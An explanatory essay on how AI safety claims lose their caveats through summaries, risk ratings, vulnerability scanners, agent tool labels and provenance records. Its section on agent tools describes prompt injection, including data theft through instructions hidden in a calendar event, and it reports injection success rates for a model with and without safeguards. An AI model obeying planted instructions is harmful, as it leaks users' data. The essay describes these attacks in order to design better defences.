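In one example, a trial found that two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, summarised the trial's conclusion by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety that was not in the conclusion.

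Compared with the original abstracts, the odds that a summary contained one of these broad conclusions were about nine times higher for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times higher for LLaMA 3.3 70B. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

Human summarisers did better. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by three of the systems with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Because this is a ratio of odds, it does not mean that broad conclusions were 4.85 times as common. If 20 per cent of the human summaries had contained one, the ratio would imply about 55 per cent of the models' summaries. The human summarisers were experts writing for other experts, and a company's press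 office might have done worse.

Asking for accuracy mostly backfired. The researchers told the models "do not introduce any inaccuracies", and the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion that the original lacked:

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
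| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. A low temperature setting reduced the odds of inaccuracy by 76 per cent.

Some of the changes the researchers counted are harmless. A well-supported finding warrants the present tense, and 54 per cent of the original abstracts already contained a broad conclusion. The researchers used each original as their standard and did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader wording. That standard is reasonable for a safety claim, because the engineer chose the past tense deliberately.

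The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and their successors may behave quite differently. They won't necessarily be better, since most of the newer models in the study overgeneralised more than the older ones. In 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues were still describing AI-written reports with conclusions stronger than their sources.

### The Columbia slide

Readers can also miss a caveat that a summary keeps. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater and presented their results on slides.

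One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A busy manager could easily take this to mean that the tiles were probably fine. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, drawing on an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, explained that "conservatism" referred to the choice of models, not the predicted damage. The caveat that the flight was "significantly outside of test database" appeared at the very bottom of the slide. The test foam had a volume of 3 cubic inches, while the piece that hit the shuttle was estimated at 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as large. Later analysis put the ratio at about 400.

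The fact that undermined the slide's title appeared only in the last two lines. The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes even after cuts, and the senior managers running the mission then spent only three minutes on the subject.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that putting an engineering analysis on a slide inevitably loses information. The Board could easily understand how a senior manager could read the slide it examined without realising that lives were at risk. It also saw NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers as a sign of poor technical communication.

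The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not conclude that the slide caused the accident. Its *Executive Summary* identifies the foam strike as the physical cause and traces the organisational causes to years of tight budgets, schedule pressure and barriers to communication, among other things. Managers had also refused the engineers' request for images of the wing. The slide was about tiles, whereas the foam had struck the wing near a carbon panel on its front edge. A clearer slide would have shown the managers how little they could learn from the tests, but it would not have described the damage that destroyed the shuttle.

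A slide about the 50 attempts could go wrong in the same way. Its title might read "Testing indicates model does not perform prohibited task", and its last line "release tools significantly different from test". Every word would be true, and the slide would pass an automated check for the caveat, but software that extracted only the title would omit it.

### From a test result to a risk rating

Companies also summarise on purpose, by turning results into ratings. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, follows this process in the system card for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. OpenAI had tested whether the model could change people's political opinions. The result passed through several steps:

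1. Articles and chatbots produced by the model were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons.
2. Under thresholds that OpenAI had registered in advance, this "marginally" moved the model's text from low to medium risk. Its voice stayed at low.
3. The scorecard gave persuasion as a whole a rating of "Medium".
4. OpenAI rated the entire model medium because that was its highest score in any category, as Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, points out.

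If a program reads only the final rating, its input leaves out that the rating depends on three of twelve comparisons, and that it concerns persuasion and not, for example, help with weapons. The input also leaves out the follow-up to the voice tests, in which the measured effects had almost disappeared after a week.

Unlike the other losses described here, this one made the model look more dangerous than the overall result suggested. Taking the highest score is a cautious rule. Samadi also considers the system card relatively strong, because a reader can still trace the rating to the evidence.

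The last step is to judge the residual risk. The GPT-4o card includes only a narrow statement of this kind, about the model imitating voices without permission after OpenAI had added controls. According to Samadi, Meta's report on its Muse Spark model shows the step more fully. Meta judged that the model's chemistry and biology abilities were probably high-risk without safeguards, and that the remaining risk was acceptable once it had added them.

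How much safeguards help can depend on a detail that a summary would drop. Samadi cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. When the model operated a computer with extended thinking, the results were:

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded with one attempt | 12.0% | 8.0% |
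| Attacks that succeeded at least once in 200 attempts | 42.9% | 50.0% |

One could truthfully report either that safeguards cut successful attacks by a third or that they made attacks slightly more successful. The apparent increase could be a single extra success, because both figures for 200 attempts are what a test with only 14 targets would produce at six and seven successes.

Suppose the prohibited-task developer adds a filter that blocks requests for the task, runs another 50 attempts without a success, and records "residual risk: acceptable". That rating describes the model and the filter together. A customer who relies on it but runs the model without the filter has no evidence about the system they are using.

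## How software and AI agents misread safety claims

Software can misapply a safety claim as easily as a person can, and its likely mistakes depend on how it reads the claim. An automated gate compares a field with a fixed value and does the same thing every time. A language model that reviews documents can interpret prose, and a person usually considers its verdict before acting on it. An AI agent finds claims during a task and acts on them itself.

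Five errors can affect all of them. Researchers have observed some of the examples in this table, and the rest would be easy mistakes to make.

| Error | Gate | Reviewing model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing field counts as good news | Skips a component with no version number and reports no flaws | Overlooks a goal with nothing beneath it | Runs a tool because it carries no warning |
| A claim stretches beyond its scope | Applies a statement about one library to a whole application | Accepts a test of one version as evidence about another | Treats a harmless tool as harmless in any combination |
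| An old claim counts as current | Never compares the expiry date with today's | Has no reliable way of knowing the date | Relies on a check that a later edit has made irrelevant |
| A self-description counts as a check | Accepts a supplier's word that a flaw does not matter | Treats the developer's summary as a finding | Believes a tool's own label |
| A well-formed record counts as a true one | Accepts whatever passes validation | Gives a fluent argument a good rating | Trusts a neatly formatted message |

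### How a scanner reads "not affected"

The best-studied gates of this kind come from software security. Most programs contain libraries that other people wrote, so a scanner compares a program's list of libraries with databases of known flaws and flags any matches. Many alerts are false alarms, because a product can include a flawed library without running the flawed part. According to OpenSSF's *Signal in the Noise* (2026), which draws on interviews with large software producers, Microsoft finds that flaws in common libraries such as curl generate hundreds of unnecessary support tickets.

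Suppliers can respond with VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), a format for declaring whether a known flaw affects a product. The possible statuses are "affected", "not affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, gives the example of a company whose product does not suffer from Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in the logging library Log4j, because the company removed the vulnerable code before shipping. In simplified notation:

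```
vulnerability:  CVE-2021-44228
product:        ABC, version 4.2
status:         not_affected
justification:  vulnerable_code_not_present
```

This safety claim is relatively good because it names one flaw and one version and gives a reason. But the reason is only the supplier's word, and the supplier may not have investigated. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for VEX* (2023) allows producers to derive VEX information from inventories, security advisories and other records. A "not affected" status could therefore come from an engineer who read the code or from a program that combined two databases.

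A "not affected" statement also takes effect immediately, because its purpose is to switch off a warning. DefectDojo, a tool for managing scanner results, imports these statements as inactive findings to suppress the matching alerts.

#### One statement and three scanners

In *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis*, Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues (2026) tested how scanners interpret the same VEX statement. They built four small Java applications that each used a library called lib1, which used an old version of Log4j with a known flaw. Three also used Log4j directly, in ways that could reach the flawed code, but their inventories did not list this direct dependency. The fourth could not reach the flawed code.

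All three scanners at first raised an alert for all four applications. The researchers then supplied a statement that lib1 was not affected.

| Scanner | Three applications that could reach the flaw | One application that could not |
|---|---|---|
| Grype | Alert stays | Alert stays |
| CVE-Bin-Tool | Alert stays | Alert stays |
| Trivy | Alert disappears | Alert disappears |
| Correct result | Alert stays | Alert disappears |

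Grype and CVE-Bin-Tool looked for a product named lib1, but they were scanning the applications rather than lib1 itself, so they never applied the statement. Trivy matched the name of the flawed component, Log4j, so it applied a claim about how lib1 uses Log4j to every use of Log4j.

Hiding a real flaw, as Trivy did in three applications, is worse than raising a false alarm, which wastes an engineer's time. However, no scanner could have got all four applications right from the inventories alone, because the inventories did not show which applications used Log4j directly. When that information is missing, it is safer to keep the alert. The experiment used one flaw and four invented applications, so it shows that the error can happen but not how common it is.

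An AI developer's claim could spread in the same way. If the developer states that "the model does not do the prohibited task when its only tool is a calculator," software could suppress warnings about every product that contains the model, including one that gives it a web browser.

A claim can also become broader than intended because someone left out a field. According to Trivy's documentation, the scanner compares processor types only if a VEX statement specifies one. A statement that doesn't specify one matches every type, so if a supplier checked only one type and forgot to specify it, Trivy applies the claim to all of them.

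Some formats make narrow claims easier than others. DevGuard's *CSAF & VEX Standards* explains that CSAF can attach a decision to one path through a product's dependencies, while CycloneDX attaches it to the component. In CycloneDX, several decisions may therefore have to share one entry, and DevGuard keeps the one that reflects the highest remaining risk. This will cause some false alarms, but it won't hide a flaw that somebody has already judged serious.

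#### Empty fields and empty reports

In *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*, Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues (2025) gave seven scanners 16 test inventories whose correct results they had worked out in advance. One inventory included a VEX statement that should have suppressed an alert. Only Dependency-Track applied it. Grype warned that it could not use statements in that format, and the other five ignored the statement without a warning.

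Ignoring a "not affected" statement is fairly harmless, because the alert stays on. The scanners' handling of missing information was more worrying. Grype and another scanner, dep-scan, skipped any component whose optional version field was empty, even if the component's identifier already contained the version number. Their reports then listed no flaws for those components, as if they had none. When a component had no identifier at all, one scanner still found its flaw, two warned that they could not check it properly, and four gave no useful warning. FOSSA, a commercial service, displayed some components without checking them for flaws.

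Rosso and colleagues point out that a scanner only returns positive results, so an empty report is not evidence that a product is secure. They deliberately chose awkward inputs, and some developers updated their tools after learning of the results, so the failures they found do not show how these scanners perform in ordinary use today.

Software sometimes fails to use information it has been given. In a second experiment, Rasheed and colleagues gave four scanners an inventory containing a renamed copy of a flawed Log4j component and a note identifying the original. Three of the scanners found a flaw when the note was in the SPDX format, but none did when it was in CycloneDX.

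Whether a report is empty also depends on the tool that produced it. In *Vexed by VEX Tools*, Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025) ran seven tools on the same 48 software packages, known as containers, and the number of flaws each tool reported ranged from 191 to 18,680. Even the two most similar tools shared only 69 per cent of their combined findings. Every tool found flaws in at least one of eight containers that Docker Hub, the site distributing them, listed as having none. A record of "no known flaws" therefore means little unless it names the tool used.

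#### Whom to believe, and for how long

A scanner that applies VEX statements correctly still needs a rule for whose statements to accept. OpenSSF reports that many companies decide by where a file is hosted, because the industry has not agreed on how to sign and verify VEX files. Its interviewees also said that some official checkers for the CSAF format miss logical errors, so a file can pass and still contradict itself.

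A VEX statement can also go out of date. An inventory usually describes a product as it was when it was built, while a VEX statement may change as people learn more about a flaw. Some formats let a supplier embed the statement in the inventory. This is convenient at release, but a consumer who keeps only that file may keep relying on a "not affected" status that the supplier has since withdrawn.

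*Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) proposes using VEX for AI agents but notes that VEX cannot describe a vulnerability that has no identifier yet. This would matter a great deal for AI models, because people keep discovering new ways to make them misbehave. If someone finds a new way to get a model to do the prohibited task, no VEX statement can cover it until it has an identifier, so a gate that looks for "affected" will find nothing.

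### Evidence that exists and evidence that is enough

A more careful gate might require a claim to come with evidence. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) examines what happens when the gate checks only that the evidence exists. The benchmark contains 64 invented cases, each about a decision an AI agent made. Typical questions are who authorised the action and which policy applied. The records are complete in eight cases. In the other 56, Solozobov removed something specific or introduced a contradiction, so the records no longer contain everything needed to answer such questions.

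Five simple rules then judged whether the evidence was sufficient:

| The rule accepts the evidence if there is | Cases accepted | Cases wrongly accepted | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log of the agent's activity | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A record that obeys its schema | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A signed or tamper-evident record | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| A full set of four standard documents | 8 | 0 | 0% |
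| A record that passes a stricter check for its format | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The overclaim rate is the number of cases wrongly accepted, divided by 64. The next table shows which changes misled the three weaker rules.

| What Solozobov changed | Log exists | Schema obeyed | Signed record exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the record of who delegated authority | Misled | Misled | Misled |
| Removed the policy that applied | Misled | Misled | Misled |
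| Made the identities contradict each other | Misled | Misled | Misled |
| Removed the model version and similar context | Misled | Misled | Correct |
| Kept only the final action | Misled | Misled | Correct |
| Removed some links between records | Misled | Correct | Misled |
| Kept only documents written afterwards | Correct | Misled | Correct |

The fourth row is similar to the engineer's problem. A record of the 50 attempts could match its schema and come with a log without showing which version of the model the developer tested.

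Within each row, a rule got either all eight cases right or all eight wrong. The 64 cases therefore amount to only eight separate tests, and "75 per cent" means that a rule failed on six of the eight conditions Solozobov chose. A different choice of conditions could have given a different figure. The benchmark shows which gaps each rule misses, but not how often real records have those gaps.

Refusing every case would also produce an overclaim rate of zero, but the two stricter rules accepted all eight complete cases. However, Solozobov acknowledges that a format's own validator can approve a record that lacks the relevant policy. The benchmark also includes a scorer that examines eight properties separately, such as the actor's identity and the authority for the action. It never accepted an incomplete case, but it classified only 56 per cent of the individual properties correctly, so it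 would be a poor guide to what was missing.

### Language models as reviewers

None of those rules could process a written explanation. A language model can, so it might flag that a test of an earlier version provides little evidence about the released one. Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, so asking a model to review them is appealing.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four arguments written in GSN, the notation of goals and solutions. The arguments were about a pump that delivers painkillers, a messaging server, a lane-management system for cars, and part of a self-driving system. Each model judged each argument on four criteria, including whether it was well formed and whether it was convincing. With three prompt styles and five repetitions, this came to 960 reviews.

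The models rated each argument from 1 (entirely correct) to 5 (entirely flawed). Their average ratings were fairly similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they agreed much less about individual arguments. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15.

Kappa can be low when most ratings bunch together, even if the reviewers give similar numbers, so this result does not quite show that the ratings were random. But the outcome of a gate that required a rating of 2 or better would have depended heavily on which model did the rating.

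The pump's safety case shows the kind of mistake the models made. One of its goals was to prevent the pump from delivering too much of the drug, and nothing in the argument supported that goal. DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. However, the safety case used the label G3 for both this goal and another about delivering too little. Gemini listed both as unsupported, although the second had plenty of support.

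All four models overlooked some unsupported goals, sometimes reported problems that didn't exist, and did not consistently list every duplicate label. A short program can find every goal with nothing beneath it and every duplicate label, so there is little reason to use a language model for those tasks. It is more useful for assessing whether the evidence fits the goal.

The models also flagged supporting documents that they had not been given. Yu and colleagues count this as unhelpful, because human experts would have the documents. I think flagging them is reasonable for a safety claim. A reviewer who has not seen the report on the 50 attempts cannot know whether it supports the goal, and should not approve the argument.

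The study had no set of correct reviews to compare with the models' answers, and a single researcher rated all the output for coherence, usefulness and how informative it was. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much more capable. The study is better evidence of what to check in an automated review than of how many errors one would contain today.

#### When a model also wrote the case

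A reviewer may increasingly face safety cases that another model wrote. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, treated 46 human-written cases and 217 cases by GPT-4o as graphs, with statements as nodes and their connections as links. They trained a neural network designed for graphs to tell the two groups apart. Its F1 score was about 0.94, where 1 would mean no mistakes.

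That is impressive, but the network may have succeeded partly by recognising the format of the cases. Of the 46 human-written cases, 39 were trees of safety requirements for drones, and none of the machine-written cases were trees.

The researchers also compared GPT-4o's cases with the human originals and concluded that the model reproduced content better than structure. In two collections, 99 and 75 per cent of the human-written statements had a counterpart in the machine-written version, but agreement on the links was only 0.18 and 0.50.

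The content comparison is weaker than it looks because the formula pairs statements without setting a minimum similarity, and the average similarity was only 0.04 in one collection and about 0.1 in the other. A machine-written case could score well just by containing enough statements. The original data contained only text, so GPT-4o added the links in a separate step, which may explain some of the structural differences.

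Wrong links would be a serious problem for reviewers, because a case can contain sensible claims and genuine test reports and still attach the reports to the wrong claims. Ikhwantri and Marijan suggest using their method to flag cases for closer human inspection. That seems right, since reviewers can know who wrote an argument without knowing whether it is sound.

Someone could also plant text in a document to sway an automated reviewer, because language models do not reliably distinguish the material they are reviewing from instructions they should follow.

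### How agents use a tool's description of itself

An agent has less time than a reviewer to question a safety claim, because it must choose its next action. Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to other software. A program called a server offers the tools, which might search a user's email or delete files. The agent's own program, called the client, determines whether to run them and whether to ask the user first.

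Since March 2025 a server has been able to attach four labels, called annotations, to each tool. All of them are optional.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value to assume if missing | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Run it without asking |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Try again after a failure |
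| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems | True | Treat its output with suspicion |

The defaults are cautious. A client should assume that an unlabelled tool can change things, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world.

Nearly a year after the annotations were introduced, the Model Context Protocol blog reported that many servers omitted them and that clients varied in how strictly they followed the defaults, but it gave no figures for either.

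Programmers can easily get the defaults wrong, because in JavaScript and several other languages a missing value counts as false when a program tests it. If a programmer writes "if destructiveHint, ask the user", the client will not ask about an unlabelled tool, even though destructiveHint defaults to true, meaning that the tool may be destructive. The same shortcut is harmless for readOnlyHint, which defaults to false. It would also have been safe if the designers had used a label called "nonDestructiveHint" instead of destructiveHint.

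#### Trusting the label

The server also writes the annotations for its own tools, so it can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original discussion how a client could use information it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

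Clients mostly use the annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation. A client might run a tool labelled read-only from a trusted server without asking, but show the user a list of files before deleting them. This is sensible if the trust is justified, as it may be when a company runs its own servers.

In practice, most clients treat a server as trusted if a user installed it, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. A person who installs a server from the internet to try it out therefore vouches for all of its labels, probably without knowing that they exist, and even if nobody has compared them with what the tools do.

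Developers of autonomous agents often find confirmations a nuisance and use a sandbox, which restricts what a tool can do regardless of its label. The blog recommends such controls wherever somebody needs a guarantee. It suggests combining annotations with other signals in a rule.

#### Accurate labels and dangerous combinations

Even an accurate annotation can mislead, because it describes only one tool. A tool that reads a calendar changes nothing, so "read-only" is a fair label for it. But researchers showed that an attacker could steal data by putting instructions in the description of a calendar event, which an agent read through a calendar server. The agent also had a tool for running code.

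The danger came from combining private data, text from a stranger and a way to send information out. A client that approved each tool separately could miss the combination. Several proposed annotations would record such properties of each tool, so a client could tighten its approvals once an agent had read untrusted text.

### When a claim justifies an action

In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) set out formally what has to be true before an AI system relies on a message. Their main example is an agent helping a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks a draft of the form and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The message that the check passed is still in the agent's context and still true of the old draft, but it no longer justifies submitting the form.

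Their framework separates several things that a single "pass" runs together. A message may have more than one possible meaning, and the system may assert only some of them. For a message *m* and a claim *c*, the main definitions come to this:

```
m supports c if
    c is a possible meaning of m, and
    accepted knowledge of the subject justifies c, and
    the sources justify the item that m refers to, and
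    that item supports c in particular

m reliably asserts c if
    the system asserts c through m, and
    m is available in the current context, uncontradicted, and
    m supports c
```

Before a system acts on the claim, the evidence must also be current, the system must have the authority to act, and the action's effects must be acceptable. An agent with a perfectly reliable check on Oma's form would still need her permission to submit it.

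The framework also gives a claim one of four statuses, depending on whether the available knowledge justifies the claim, its negation, both or neither. The "neither" status separates missing evidence from evidence that the claim is false, a distinction that a field limited to "true" or "false" cannot record.

Alglave and Cousot give an example in which the framework catches an error about versions. A faulty component uses successful checks on the first draft to produce a message that the second draft is ready. The message is in the context, and no other message contradicts it. But neither the sources nor the accepted rules justify its claim, so the framework classifies it as an unsupported assertion.

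They also examine systems that store different things as if they were the same. For example, if an app reduces a clear passport scan and a blurred one to identical thumbnails, it can no longer determine whether the digits are legible. The engineer's results database loses the sample size in the same way.

One of their theorems applies directly to gates. A sound gate, meaning one that never approves an unacceptable action, can approve an action only if it would be acceptable in every situation that could have produced the information the gate received. If a safe situation and an unsafe one can produce the same information, the gate has to refuse in both or obtain more information, because no code can tell them apart from that information alone.

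The framework requires somebody to supply the subject knowledge, the meanings of the messages, the rules about which sources support which claims, and the policy on what the system may do. It does not check that any of these are right. Deciding whether a system can safely merge two claims is also computationally hard in general. Unlike passport renewal, which has official rules, AI safety has no agreed list of what justifies believing that a model cannot do something.

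### The 50 attempts, read three ways

Suppose a customer wants to use the released model in a support service with internet access. The developer has published the entry "prohibited task: pass" along with the safety case for the 50 attempts.

The customer's gate checks for a pass. If it searches by the model's general name, much as Trivy searched for Log4j, it will find the earlier version's result and approve the released version. If it searches for the exact version, it will find nothing, and its decision will depend on how the programmer set it to handle a missing result. Alglave and Cousot's theorem suggests that even an exact match would not be enough. A "pass" does not rule out that the model can do the task, so a sound gate with no other information would have to refuse approval.

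A language model reviewing the safety case could catch a problem that no gate checking only the result could catch. It might read the assumption that internet access would not help the model being assessed, compare it with the customer's plans and object. But another reviewing model might miss the assumption, or the same one might miss it on a second attempt. A reviewer that received only the careless export of goals and solutions would never see the assumption, and would have to infer from the title of the two transcripts that they count against the goal.

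An agent setting up the service might look up the entry, note that the model passed, and move on. An hour later it might switch to a newer version of the model or add a tool for running code, but the note would remain in its context unchanged. The agent could safely pass on the developer's narrow result to the customer, but it could not use that result to justify this deployment. It could instead stop and ask the developer for a test with internet access.

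## What provenance fields can and cannot establish

Before relying on "prohibited task: pass", a customer might want to know which test the entry came from and who ran it. Provenance is the record of who produced a piece of evidence, by what process, from what inputs and when. A good record would reveal some of the engineer's caveats even if nobody had written them down as caveats. Cryptography can make the record very hard to forge, but a claim with perfect provenance can still go well beyond its evidence.

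### Tracing a claim back to its test

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, has a general model of provenance called PROV. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define its main parts:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea.
- An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.
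- A derivation links a new entity to an older one that somebody transformed, updated or built on to make it.

In PROV's notation, slightly simplified, the history of the 50 attempts might look like this:

```
entity(claim, [about="released_model"])
wasDerivedFrom(claim, score)
wasDerivedFrom(score, transcripts)
wasGeneratedBy(transcripts, test_run)
used(test_run, preview_model)
wasAssociatedWith(test_run, developer)
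wasAttributedTo(released_model, developer)
```

A program can trace the claim back through the score and the transcripts to the test run. The trace shows that the run used the preview model, although the claim is about the released one, and that the same developer made the model and ran the test. The engineer only had to record what happened, without deciding whether either fact warranted a warning. The "about" label is invented for this example because PROV's relations cover where a thing came from, not what it concerns.

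The same method can show when two records come from the same test run. If a website's entry and a customer's finding both derive from this score, a search tool can trace them to that run and treat them as copies. If an outsider repeated the test, the new score would trace to a different run, even if it was also 0.0. This works only if everyone who copies the score keeps its identifier and records the derivation. If somebody just retypes the number from a press release, the tool can't trace it to the run.

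PROV also lets the author decide what counts as a derivation. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes paint and never applies it to the canvas. The painting would not normally derive from that paint, but PROV has no rule for such cases. An author could therefore list an impressive outside report as a source even if it had no influence on the claim. Even a genuine derivation may be a poor inference. For example, "the model failed 50 times" and "the model is safe" could both derive from the same score.

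PROV can record who wrote the provenance statements by grouping them into a named bundle and attributing the bundle to an agent. This would be useful in the example, where the developer probably wrote every line.

A provenance chain leaves out any run that nobody recorded. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a finding that one leading AI company tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published the top scorer. That score could still have had impeccable provenance. Likewise, the engineer's employer could run the 50 attempts on several days and publish the chain for the best day.

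### Hashes and signatures

Anyone who can edit a provenance record can falsify it, so producers often protect records with hashes and signatures. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A signer creates a digital signature with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

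For the engineer's record, the process would be:

1. The developer computes the record's hash.
2. The developer signs the hash with its private key and publishes the signature with the record.
3. The customer gets the developer's public key from a source they trust.
4. The customer hashes the copy they received and checks that the signature matches that hash.

If the signature check succeeds, the record has not changed since somebody with the private key signed it. That person probably works for the developer, unless the key was stolen. A hash without a signature shows only that two files are identical. If the hash is on the same web page as the record, anyone who can alter one can alter both.

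| What happened | Does the signature check catch it? |
|---|---|
| A website changed a score of 0.04 to 0.0 | Yes |
| A stranger published a record in the developer's name | Yes |
| The engineer left out the sample size before signing | No |
| The developer never ran the test | No |

In an example from *In-Toto Attestations*, part of the documentation for the software-signing project Sigstore, a signed statement passes every signature check although its entire content is the word "foo". The consumer needs a separate policy to reject it. *MathLedger* (2026) describes a system for recording experiments, whose package of hashed evidence comes with a disclaimer that it does not validate correctness, safety, alignment or legal compliance. Some of the hashed content consists of placeholders, which a hash protects as well as it protects real results.

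Signatures are also of limited use against laundering, because they protect a file and most laundering creates a new one. When a customer's software converts the record into another format, the developer's signature no longer matches, even if the conversion was faithful. The customer can sign the new version, but that signature shows only that the customer vouches for it. Including a link to the signed original and its hash in the new version would let a later reader compare the two.

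### Attestations attached to a file

One widely used attestation format comes from in-toto, a project for making verifiable claims about how people produce software. Its *Statement layer specification* defines three main fields. The subject identifies one or more files by hash, the predicate type names the kind of claim, and the predicate holds the details.

Consumers match an attestation to a file by its hash alone. As in Zhao's framework, the hash would show that the attestation concerns the preview model and not the released one. However, a hash of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) does not cover the tools or instructions a customer adds. A model with a calculator and the same model with a web browser would have the same hash. An attestation can cover more than the weights. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026),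 a Microsoft service lets users verify which versions of the model, the software running it and the system prompt (its standing instructions) are approved.

GitHub lets programmers attach attestations to the software they build. Its checking tool used to accept a file with any attestation, even one that only listed its components. GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025) announced that the tool would look for build provenance by default. The same update made verification "monotonic", meaning that once a file has passed, adding another attestation cannot make it fail.

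This rule makes sense for software, because without it somebody could block a legitimate release by adding a malformed attestation. It would be dangerous for safety tests. If an outside tester repeated the prohibited task and attested to two successes in 50 attempts, a gate that had accepted the developer's attestation would still accept it. GitHub's *Managing the lifecycle of artifact attestations* advises producers to delete an attestation when consumers should no longer trust the file. A developer who discovers a caveat late would therefore have to delete the old attestation and issue a new one, and people could no longer find the old one on GitHub.

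### When a verdict stands in for the evidence

Checking all the attestations for a product can take a lot of work, so a consumer may prefer to rely on someone who has already done it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that grades how well producers protect software from tampering, has a format for this called the Verification Summary Attestation. A verifier checks the evidence against a policy and signs the verdict. Consumers who trust the verifier can then accept the verdict without seeing the evidence.

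SLSA's format allows custom levels, so an auditor could adapt it to the prohibited task:

```
subject:             hash of the tested model
verifier:            Example Auditor
policy:              prohibited-task policy
verificationResult:  PASSED
verifiedLevels:      PROHIBITED_TASK_TESTED
```

There is a good case for such delegation. SLSA says that a producer may have to keep a supplier's name confidential, or may not want to reveal a security fix before its release. Oracle's *How to use Verification Summary Attestations* describes a software team that keeps its build process private but publishes that someone has verified it. AI developers have a stronger reason for secrecy, because transcripts of a model attempting something dangerous could help someone do it. Delegation also saves work. Detailed source code provenance comes in many formats, and SLSA's *Source* says that it may be too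 burdensome for some uses. Consumers who have a summary don't have to check the detailed provenance.

The main risk is that people will rely on a verdict after the conditions that made it true have changed. SLSA required the time of verification in version 1.0 of the summary format, but made it optional in version 1.1. The format has no expiry field. Consumers must carry out seven checks, including those on the signature, the file's hash and the result, but none involves the date.

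Treating a provenance record as permanently valid is defensible for software, since a file that came from a secure server will always have come from there. But a safety result can become outdated while the model's hash stays the same, because somebody may discover a new way of prompting the model to do the prohibited task after it has passed the test.

The auditor could add a field such as "valid only without internet access". SLSA permits extra fields but requires consumers to ignore any they do not recognise, so an older gate would still release the model for use with a web browser. SLSA also requires the policy's name but only recommends its hash, so the same name might later refer to a stricter or looser policy.

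Verifiers do not always fill in every field. SLSA requires the verified levels field, but Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* says its own tool, Macaron, currently leaves it empty. SLSA also warns that a summary offers no protection if someone, such as a malicious insider, has compromised the verifier.

### Proving that a test ran as stated

With an ordinary signature, a consumer has to take the developer's word that the test took place. Researchers have been working on stronger proof, mostly with enclaves. An enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what runs there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one as follows:

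1. The enclave starts, and the chip signs a hash of the software inside, using a secret key that only the chip holds. The developer and the auditor check the signature and the hash.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions and scoring code. Neither sees the other's material.
3. The enclave runs the test.
4. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the code. The enclave publishes this in a public log.
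5. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, the software compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ.

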